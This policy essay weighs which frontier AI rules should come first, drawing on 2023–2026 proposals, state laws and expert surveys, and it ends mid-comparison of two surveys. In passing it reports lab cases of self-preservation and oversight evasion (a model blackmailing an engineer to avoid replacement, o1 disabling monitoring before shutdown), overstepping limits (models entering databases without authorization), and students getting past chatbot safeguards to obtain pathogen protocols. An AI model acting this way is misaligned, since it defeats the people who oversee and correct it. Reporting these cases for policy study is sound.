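# Which AI regulations should come first: the priorities proposed for frontier models and the evidence for each

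## What is being regulated and the rules proposed for it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other computer programs, although its developer did not build it for any one of those jobs. Frontier AI regulation means the laws, most of them proposed, that place duties on the companies training such models. No legislature can adopt every proposal at once, so much of the debate is about which rule should come first.

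Few companies make these models. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while running a finished model costs far less, so a handful of makers serve a very large number of users. Regulating the makers is attractive largely because there are so few of them compared with users.

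"Frontier" models can mean those at the cutting edge, a group that changes with every release, or those above a fixed level of risk, a group that only grows. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in the summer of 2023, drew this distinction and thought the cutting edge was the more workable target for regulation because that is where governments know least about what is coming. In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined frontier models by risk, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. A fixed computation threshold at first covers only cutting-edge models, but as training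 runs grow, it also covers models that are no longer at the cutting edge.

### Why lawmakers treat these models separately

Most products are regulated according to their use. Medical regulators oversee software that reads X-rays, and banking regulators oversee software that approves loans. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer usually offers it to anyone with an account. Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for a few safety-critical sectors would therefore miss some of the worst risks. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer noticing, users find ways around safeguards, and a model cannot be recalled once it has leaked or its developer has published it openly.

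One of these risks is misuse. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), written for California legislators, describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots. Within an hour, they had got around the safeguards, identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and obtained detailed protocols for making them. Nobody in the exercise made anything, and producing a working pathogen takes much more than a written protocol, so the exercise is evidence about access to knowledge more than about the likelihood of an attack.

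Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In 2025 the committee's evidence came from laboratory tests. In one, researchers let a model learn that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about what such tests imply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out its law, reports that risks once hypothetical are now documented. Its examples are models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization.

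Models can also cause harm before they go on sale. Developers use new models inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. A law that takes effect at the point of sale would cover neither case. Anderljung and colleagues compared unreleased models to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights.

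One serious objection to regulating only large general-purpose models is that narrow ones can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for drug discovery to favor toxic molecules, and in six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. That system was nowhere near the frontier as defined here. Anderljung and colleagues left such tools out of their definition because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. This is reasonable, but it means that frontier regulation covers only some of the dangerous models, even if it works perfectly.

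### The candidate rules

A compute threshold determines which developers the other rules cover. Training a model consists of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), and a law can place duties on any developer whose training run exceeds a set number, such as 10^26. Road law similarly requires a different licence to drive lorries above a certain weight, because weight is easy to measure and roughly tracks the damage a crash would do. Some bills instead use an entity-based threshold, which depends on facts about the company, such as its spending on research.

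Disclosure rules centre on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when they appear. The developer must publish the framework and, usually, report on each major new model. Developers choose their own safety practices, but regulators and the public can check whether they follow what they published. Leading developers were publishing such documents before any law required it, though *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) found the practice inconsistent across companies.

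An incident reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government within a fixed time about certain serious events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a model's escape from control. The government can then act on a pattern that a single developer might not see, much as a health department can act on a measles outbreak when clinics report their cases.

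Bills often mention evaluations and audits in the same clause, but the two are different. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. An audit is an outside examination of a company's safety practices and claims, and may include evaluations.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened, through private lawsuits or penalties that the state seeks in court. The prospect of paying is supposed to give the developer, who knows more about the model than any official does, a reason to prevent harm. A dog owner who expects to pay for a bite likewise has a reason to build a good fence, even if no inspector checks it.

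A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before releasing a model, or before training one at all. Drug companies face a similar rule, since they cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has approved it. A power to stop lets an official who finds a danger order the developer to withdraw a model or shut it down, as a health inspector can close a restaurant. The developer does not need approval beforehand.

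### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that a rule should come first may mean that legislators should pass it earliest. They may instead mean that it matters most and should be kept if only one rule can pass, or that other rules cannot work without it, even if those rules matter more.

The most important rule may have to wait for another rule, as audits show. Suppose a legislator believes that outside audits would prevent more harm than any other proposal. Auditors would first need a standard, because without one they can describe a company's practices but cannot say whether they pass. California has a version of this problem. Its SB 813 sets up a voluntary class of auditors with state credentials, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the criteria for choosing them are not due until 1 May 2027, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety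 Overview*.

A frontier law needs a compute threshold, or some other test of what it covers, before almost any of its other rules can bind anyone. This test protects nobody by itself, and hardly anyone would call it the most important part of the law, although much of the drafting effort goes into it.

Toner and Fist based their 2023 recommendation on timing and on which rules depended on others. They judged that rules giving the government information about frontier development, such as a register of large models, were ready to enact. They considered mandatory assessment before release premature, because experts had not agreed on a set of tests and agencies lacked the staff to judge the results. They proposed that developers begin by reporting the tests they already ran, which regulators could turn into requirements over time. This order does not imply that information matters more than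 safe models, so a person who ranks licensing highest could accept the whole sequence and would dispute only how long the early steps should take.

### From the 2023 proposals to the disclosure laws

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence a few months earlier. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which are among the companies such rules would regulate. They proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. These ranged from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to licensing. They thought governments could start on standards and reporting at once. Licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other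 approaches looked inadequate, and they did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point. They also warned that regulating too quickly could lock in bad rules and that regulation can entrench the leading companies.

The reporting part became federal policy within months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of models above the threshold had to report how they protected their model weights and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. These duties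 gave the government information but no power to block a model's release. They were also easy to undo, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to enact nearly all the proposed rules in one bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and an outside auditor. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for violations that caused harms such as death, injury or property damage could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training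 for a first offence, and 30 percent for later ones. A new state board would have overseen the system, and cloud companies would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the liability, shutdown and cloud-monitoring provisions were particularly controversial. Critics feared that the shutdown duty would hurt open-source development and that the monitoring would amount to customer surveillance.

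Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave a different main reason. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. The drug-discovery experiment gives some support to his point about small models. But a law based on actual risk needs a reliable way to measure risk, and in 2024 there was no agreed set of tests. The successor bill Newsom signed a year later still used the figure of 10^26.

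After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. Ziosi and colleagues explain the approach as a response to two risks of regulating AI, that acting early may lock in rules that do not work and that waiting may leave people exposed. Disclosure is meant to address both. Companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, officials check it, and later laws can draw on what the officials learn. SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, roughly follows this model and became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in 2026.

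That is an argument for disclosure as the rule that others depend on. The political history suggests that disclosure also came first partly because companies could accept it. Phillips-Robins and Singer trace the turn from liability to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had passed. Disclosure's early success in legislatures is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it prevents.

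As of early December 2026, the European Union, through its AI Act, and three American states have binding laws written for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the states as California, New York and Illinois, and describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed no equivalent, though the Trump administration wants a light federal law that would preempt, or displace, the state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with five developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 adds a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*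 (2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares such a model with other trusted partners, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes compulsory licensing.

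## The case for acting quickly and the case for precise rules

Legislators have to choose among these rules before anyone can measure most of the risks well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international report on AI safety by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a government acts on thin evidence, its measures may be useless or unnecessary. If it waits, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave it no time to respond. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, November 2026) adds that a bad early rule may become entrenched and stay in force long after people have noticed the mistake.

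The problem predates AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI policy, describes it as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the risks of a technology are hard to forecast until many people use it, and by then it is hard to regulate. One expert consulted for the study pointed out that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed.

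Some people respond that governments should wait for evidence of harm and rely on existing law in the meantime. Others would start by requiring developers to hand over information, and a third group would set binding safety standards at once.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Laws against fraud, negligence and computer crime apply whether or not the offender used a chatbot, so a country with no AI statute still regulates AI to some extent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in one of Harvard's law journals, describes the demand for new statutes as a reflex that has followed inventions from the printing press to generative AI. It calls the belief that fast-changing technology needs fast lawmaking "often wrong".

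*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view in order to criticize it. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can put a meaningful probability on disaster from human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate it against.

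Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of the risks. They did not define "highly committal", but they did support some measures. They favored more transparency, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a demonstrated capability, to candidate policies. This could let people who disagree about whether a danger will appear agree in advance on how to respond if it does.

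Waiting for evidence before regulating works only if the evidence emerges on its own and before the harm occurs. Existing law has a related weakness, because courts usually act only after someone has been hurt. That may be tolerable for a biased hiring tool, where a judge can award damages, but court action after the fact is of little use against a pandemic.

### Requiring information first

In a paper written partly as a reply to Bommasani and colleagues, Casper and colleagues argued that the available evidence on AI is biased, so a legislator who waits for it will systematically miss certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people,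 for example, but subtler prejudice survives in the words the model associates with them. A clean safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it was destroyed.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing understanding. If a registration rule covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to fill in some unnecessary forms, which they consider a negligible burden.

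Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including model registration, risk assessments, documentation of security measures, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that the rules should be mandatory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may be used in court. Casper and colleagues would require the documents and let courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors. This blurs the distinction between process and substance that their argument depends on, because a developer that can lose a lawsuit for taking less care than a rival is under pressure to change its conduct as well as its paperwork.

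The two groups were closer than the tone of the reply suggests. Both wanted better transparency and incident reporting, and both saw a use for a registry. But Bommasani and colleagues thought how much to disclose, and to whom, needed further study, while Casper and colleagues wanted legal duties straight away. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. That is a fair criticism, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong. By June 2025 the gap had narrowed further. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report*, which recommended rules that generate evidence and counted simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm.

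*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this approach. Winter and Bullock start from the premise that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. That means collecting reports, testing models, hiring experts and building secure channels for sensitive information. Agencies need years to do these things, so they have to start before an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months.

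Critics worry that officials who have the means to regulate will look for reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to keep agencies in check. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them. Casper and colleagues add that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because people concluded from the information that such rules were needed.

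A harder problem is that a government could receive an accurate report about a dangerous model and still have no power to stop its release. Winter and Bullock expect binding rules to follow if the danger becomes clear, but they also point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If serious harm comes within a few months of a clear warning, a plan that depends on passing a new statute in that time may fail.

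### Setting binding standards first

That possibility is the main reason to set standards before the evidence is complete. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was an attempt to do this. Some advocates want licensing, which would require developers to show that their models are safe. One argument for this is that a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe can outweigh a large chance of ordinary benefits. Another comes from an expert consulted by Ojanen and colleagues, who warned that if regulators wait until everyone uses a technology, the market may already have settled into an unsafe pattern that is even harder to change.

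Winter and Bullock reject the strict version of this precautionary principle, under which nobody may take a potentially dangerous action until they have proved it safe. No revolutionary technology could pass such a test. They have more sympathy for the European version, which weighs the disadvantages of regulating against those of not regulating. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that research will continue in authoritarian states if democracies restrict it. The benefits in the first claim are as speculative as the risks they are supposed to offset, and the second claim depends on how far behind the authoritarian states are.

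Their strongest evidence is that governments have been poor at predicting technology. They cite nuclear power, where they think regulatory barriers kept clean energy too expensive and so probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they do not conclude that governments should have left nuclear technology unregulated, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Their example supports strict control of the most dangerous uses and caution about regulating the rest, but this only helps legislators who can tell which uses are the most dangerous.

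### What earlier technologies can teach

The California working group looked for guidance in the history of other industries, concentrating on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome.

Its first case is the internet. The early protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were writing about the weak security of computer systems and suggesting improvements. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became harder to remove as more people and businesses depended on the network. The working group concluded that safety has to be part of a design from early on.

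This applies only partly to AI. The Department of Defense was building the internet, so it could have changed the design without regulating anyone, whereas private companies build frontier models. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson, that the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged well. Both readings could be correct, because the internet was insecure but very useful, and nobody knows how much less useful stricter rules would have made it.

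Tobacco is a better argument against waiting. Researchers had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own studies supported this, but the companies paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The case illustrates both sides of the dilemma, because Congress acted late and its weak first rule then preempted tougher action by the states.

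The working group said explicitly that it was not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco firms. The two industries also differ in what they know. Tobacco firms were hiding research they had already done, and a duty to publish would have exposed it. Much of the research on the most severe AI risks did not exist in 2025, so a disclosure rule could not have revealed it.

The working group cited the energy industry's climate forecasts as a reason for governments to treat simulations as evidence, and applied the same reasoning to laboratory tests of AI. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute described a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide levels by 2000 as realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. In one AI test, OpenAI's o1 model was given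 signs that people were monitoring it and would shut it down, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. But climate models rest on physics that outsiders can check. The o1 test is good evidence that the behavior is possible, but it gives no estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

The working group also described pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over the past four decades. When legislators required belts, they already had a device they could see and test. Builders and officials worked out building codes through long trial and error, and a bad rule about staircases did only local damage. The working group acknowledged that AI is harder to contain within borders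 and that individuals cannot opt out of its effects on society. These three cases support precise, binding rules once a remedy is known, but they are much less helpful to a legislator who has to act before then.

### How a precise rule stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, explains how a rule can fail even when everybody obeys it. When a law's purpose, such as safe driving, is difficult to enforce directly, legislators choose a proxy that officials can check, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60, but the proxy is close enough to be worth having. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy fails to serve the purpose. The rule may then cover too little, too much, or both.

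The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes and wrote detailed rules, including royalties, for devices that copied "digital musical recordings", a term it defined to exclude music stored on a computer's hard drive. A few years later a company began selling the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive, and a federal appeals court found that the Act did not apply. The law was obsolete less than six years after it passed, and more precision would not have helped because Congress had written the rules for a different technology.

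In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but it defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

A proxy can also be accurate at first and become less so over time. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept improving, and between 1994 and 2000 the government raised the limit six times, finally to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could achieve the purpose of the restrictions, but the government kept using the same metric until 2006. A compute threshold for AI models could become less accurate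 in a similar way.

These examples show that misspecification happens but not how often, because the article covers selected failures and does not compare them systematically with rules in older fields. They do weaken the argument that waiting will produce more accurate rules. A later rule will be more accurate only if legislators have learned something in the meantime and the technology has stopped changing in ways that make the definition out of date.

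### An invented example

How much entrenchment matters depends on the numbers. Nobody has real ones for frontier AI, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose that a technology causes 10 units of expected harm a month. A coarse rule, available now, would prevent 4 units a month but cause 2 units of loss through unnecessary compliance work and useful products that are never released, for a net benefit of 2. A precise rule would prevent 7 units a month and cause no such loss, but it will not be ready until month 24. The government is planning for 36 months.

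| Choice | Net benefit, first 24 months | Net benefit, last 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the precise rule | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Adopt the coarse rule, then replace it | 48 | 84 | 132 |
| Adopt the coarse rule and never replace it | 48 | 24 | 72 |

Acting now gives the best result if the government later replaces the coarse rule and the worst if it does not. If *p* is the chance that the coarse rule becomes entrenched, the expected value of acting now is 132 × (1 − *p*) + 72 × *p*, or 132 − 60*p*. This is more than the alternative's value of 84 when *p* is below 80 percent, so the government should act now unless entrenchment is at least that likely.

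The result depends heavily on how efficient the coarse rule is. If it wastes 3.5 units a month, its net benefit is 0.5 units a month. Adopting it and later replacing it yields 96 units in total, while never replacing it yields 18. In that case, acting now beats waiting only if the chance of entrenchment is below about 15 percent.

Lengthening the planning period to 60 months, with the other original figures unchanged, also lowers the limit, from 80 percent to about 27 percent, because an entrenched rule has longer to keep out a better one. Someone who expects a statute to last for decades therefore has reason to be more cautious than someone planning for the next three years, even if they agree about everything else.

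The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the precise rule is certain to arrive on time. Suppose instead that a disclosure rule prevents no harm, but regulators learn enough from it to finish the precise rule six months early. The precise rule would then run for 18 months and prevent 126 units of harm instead of 84. The disclosure rule would be worth having if its total cost were less than those 42 extra units. This calculation illustrates the argument of Casper and colleagues, which holds only if disclosures do speed up the precise rule.

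### Keeping an early rule replaceable

If entrenchment is the main danger of acting early, legislators can add a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. This prevents permanent entrenchment, but the law may lapse before its replacement is ready. In the original example, a coarse rule that expired in month 24 with no successor would yield 48 units, compared with 72 if it had stayed in force. A sunset is therefore worthwhile only if it makes legislators more likely to pass the precise rule. If the chance that they never pass it is 50 percent without a sunset, the sunset has to reduce that chance to below about 36 percent. For the more wasteful version of the rule, the threshold is about 46 percent, because less is lost when the rule expires. Sunsets are therefore best suited to rules whose value is doubtful from the start.

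A review clause is gentler because it leaves the rule in force while requiring an agency to check at set times whether the rule still serves its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, though they work well in some other countries. A statement of purpose in the statute gives reviewers a standard to measure the rule against and helps judges interpret a definition that has become outdated.

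Legislators can also fix the purpose of a law and let an agency update the definitions. American agencies normally have to invite public comment and wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect, but they can move faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within the limits. A year later the department announced a rule covering the redesigned chips, and it took effect in less than a week.

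Letting an agency act this quickly is less democratic, because the public has less say and officials, unlike legislators, are not elected. The Supreme Court has also limited how much authority Congress can delegate. Winter and Bullock think the flexibility is worth some sacrifice, provided that Congress and the White House supervise the agency. They also suggest if-then rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only if a specified event occurs. These would shorten the dangerous gap between a warning and a new statute, but someone would still have to define the event, and that definition would be another proxy.

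Delegation works only for the parts of a law that the legislature leaves open. The EU's regulators can revise much of the AI Act's detail but cannot change its basic decision to regulate models instead of companies. According to Winter and Bullock, that decision has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. Officials who have the power to update a rule may also still change the wrong thing. The American government repeatedly adjusted its supercomputer limit while the measure itself was becoming meaningless. An agency needs people who can recognize when this is happening, and the European experts consulted by Ojanen and colleagues rated enforcement resources as more important to keeping the AI Act current than any feature of its drafting.

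## What expert surveys rank first

No one has tested which frontier AI laws prevent more harm, and those in force are too new to compare fairly, so researchers have surveyed experts. In two surveys, experts judged possible rules, and the results on mandatory outside audits were nearly opposite. In two later surveys, experts assessed the dangers of AI, which is less directly relevant to choosing rules.

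### Rules judged on the assumption of good enforcement

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reports an August 2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures against systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The survey covered four areas of risk: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts, who worked in these areas or in AI safety, rated how far they agreed that each measure would be effective if a competent regulator enforced it.

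| Measure | Share of experts agreeing, lowest to highest of the four risk areas |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |

These ranges overlap too much to give a firm order, but each measure had a clear majority for every kind of risk. Registration, under which developers notify the government of large training runs, came near the bottom.

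Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to pick the ten measures they would most like to see combined. Nearly two-thirds chose outside audits. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessment each appeared on a little over half of the lists, and registration on fewer than one in five. If the experts had picked at random from the 27 measures, each measure would have appeared on 37 percent of lists, so they chose registration much less often than chance would predict.

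Audits led the lists of favorites, while incident reporting had the highest agreement. These results can differ because agreement measures how many experts think a rule would help, not how much they think it would help. Suppose nine in ten experts expect rule A to cut a risk by 2 percent, six in ten expect rule B to cut it by 30 percent, and the others expect no effect. Rule A has 90 percent agreement and rule B only 60 percent, yet the average expected cut is 1.8 percent for A and 18 percent for B. A legislator who can pass only one rule needs to know the size of the effect, which agreement ratings do not measure.

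The poor result for registration is fair evidence that it is not the most important rule, but weak evidence against passing it early. The experts were judging whether each measure would reduce risk, and a register reduces hardly any risk by itself. It supports other rules by telling officials whom to inspect and whose reports to expect. The result therefore does little to undermine Toner and Fist, who thought in 2023 that a register of large models was ready to enact, or Casper and colleagues, who put registration on their list of process rules. A better argument against a register is that Sexton could count the makers of frontier models on two hands, so officials may already know who they are.

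The assumption of a competent regulator probably raised the ratings of audits more than those of most measures. Toner and Fist thought mandatory assessment premature partly because of a staff shortage, and the assumption removes that objection and perhaps some of their worry about tests. Whistleblower protection depends less on a specialist agency, because employees notice the problems and courts can enforce the protection. The ratings are more useful to a legislature that plans to build a good agency and needs to choose its tasks than to one that has no such agency and no money for one.

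The experts also considered many of the measures technically feasible, meaning a developer or an auditor could carry them out. That is easier than getting a legislature to require them.

Only six respondents (7.9 percent) came from industry, so the high ratings for audits come almost entirely from people who would never have to undergo one. It is hard to say whether more industry respondents would have improved the results, because companies know the most about what a rule would cost them but also have the strongest motive to exaggerate that cost.

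Liability was not among the 27 measures. Some experts wrote it in, along with fines, which suggests they thought it belonged on the list. But experts had to think of write-ins unprompted, so the number of write-ins doesn't show how liability would have ranked if it had been listed. These results therefore can't support the claim that audits should come before liability, because the experts didn't compare the two.

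The top-rated item also combines a duty to tell the government about a model that escaped control with an arrangement in which companies warn one another about attempted break-ins. Companies may welcome the warnings while resisting the duty to report to the government. An expert who cared about only one of these measures could still have agreed with the whole item.

### Rules judged for American politics

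*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic result. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research organization, and used the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s.

In a Delphi study, each expert first rates the options and gives reasons, without the other experts learning who wrote what. The organizers then show everyone the group's ratings and reasons, and the experts may change their answers. After two or three rounds, the organizers report the group's final ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous name, and the exchange of reasons clears up disagreements that came from reading a question differently. Suppose most of a panel rates audits as easy to introduce, and one member points out that no agency has anyone qualified to supervise the auditors.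 In the next round, the others may lower their ratings because they have learned something or because they dislike differing from the group, and the ratings alone will look the same in both cases. The written reasons are the best way to tell which happened, so they are at least as valuable as the scores.

RAND's panel had 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, they considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give people a reason to make an AI catastrophe less likely. They were uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories, and by the end they were more doubtful about feasibility than at the start.

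The panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising categories. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that decision-makers might do better to concentrate on promising measures that states, companies and other private bodies can carry out without the federal government.

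They name structured disclosure programs and legal safe harbors for researchers as examples of near-term improvements. A disclosure program gives outsiders a recognized way to report a flaw and sets out what the company will do about it. Software companies have run such programs for years, often with cash rewards. A safe harbor protects researchers who follow certain rules from being sued or prosecuted for their research. For example, someone who checks whether a chatbot will help make a nerve agent may be breaking the company's terms of service by asking. Without protection, a careful person might not run the test, or might not report the result.

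These incentives partly address a problem raised by Casper and colleagues, which is that companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues would compel companies to record them, while the measures favored by RAND's panel would make looking for dangers safer or more rewarding. Those measures work best on people who already want to look, such as academics and independent testers, and do less to influence a developer that would prefer not to know.

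The panel rated voluntary standards well and mandatory ones badly, so its doubts seem to concern compulsion more than standards themselves. Voluntary standards may have done well partly because they demand so little, which makes them easy to introduce. A company can ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes, and leading developers' voluntary safety frameworks were inconsistent before the states began to legislate. A more feasible measure can have less effect, so a high feasibility score should not count as a sign that a measure would change much.

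RAND's summary of its findings places liability and a legal duty to publish a safety framework in neither the best nor the worst group. The study therefore gives only indirect support to California's SB 53. The panel favored rewarding people for disclosing risks, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order midway through the two-month study, which probably affected how experts rated what Washington might do. The state laws passed since then fit the conclusion that progress would come from the states. Congress's inaction fits the forecast too, although less than two years is a short test of a prediction about the next five to ten. The administration's wish to preempt state laws now threatens the route the panel considered most open.

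Using these ratings to advise Congress is also somewhat circular. A state official can reasonably treat federal inaction as a fact and plan around it, but a senator's own choices are part of what the experts were predicting. If enough senators drop mandatory audits because experts consider them unlikely to pass, the prediction will come true even though no one has shown that audits are a bad idea. Feasibility still matters, because no single senator controls the outcome, but it should weigh less the more power the reader has to change it.

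### Why the two disagree about audits

Audits were near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other, although the fieldwork was only about five months apart.

| | Uuk and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76, of whom six came from industry | 24, all based in the United States |
| Fieldwork | August 2024 | January–February 2025 |
| Format | Survey of individual opinions | Three Delphi rounds |
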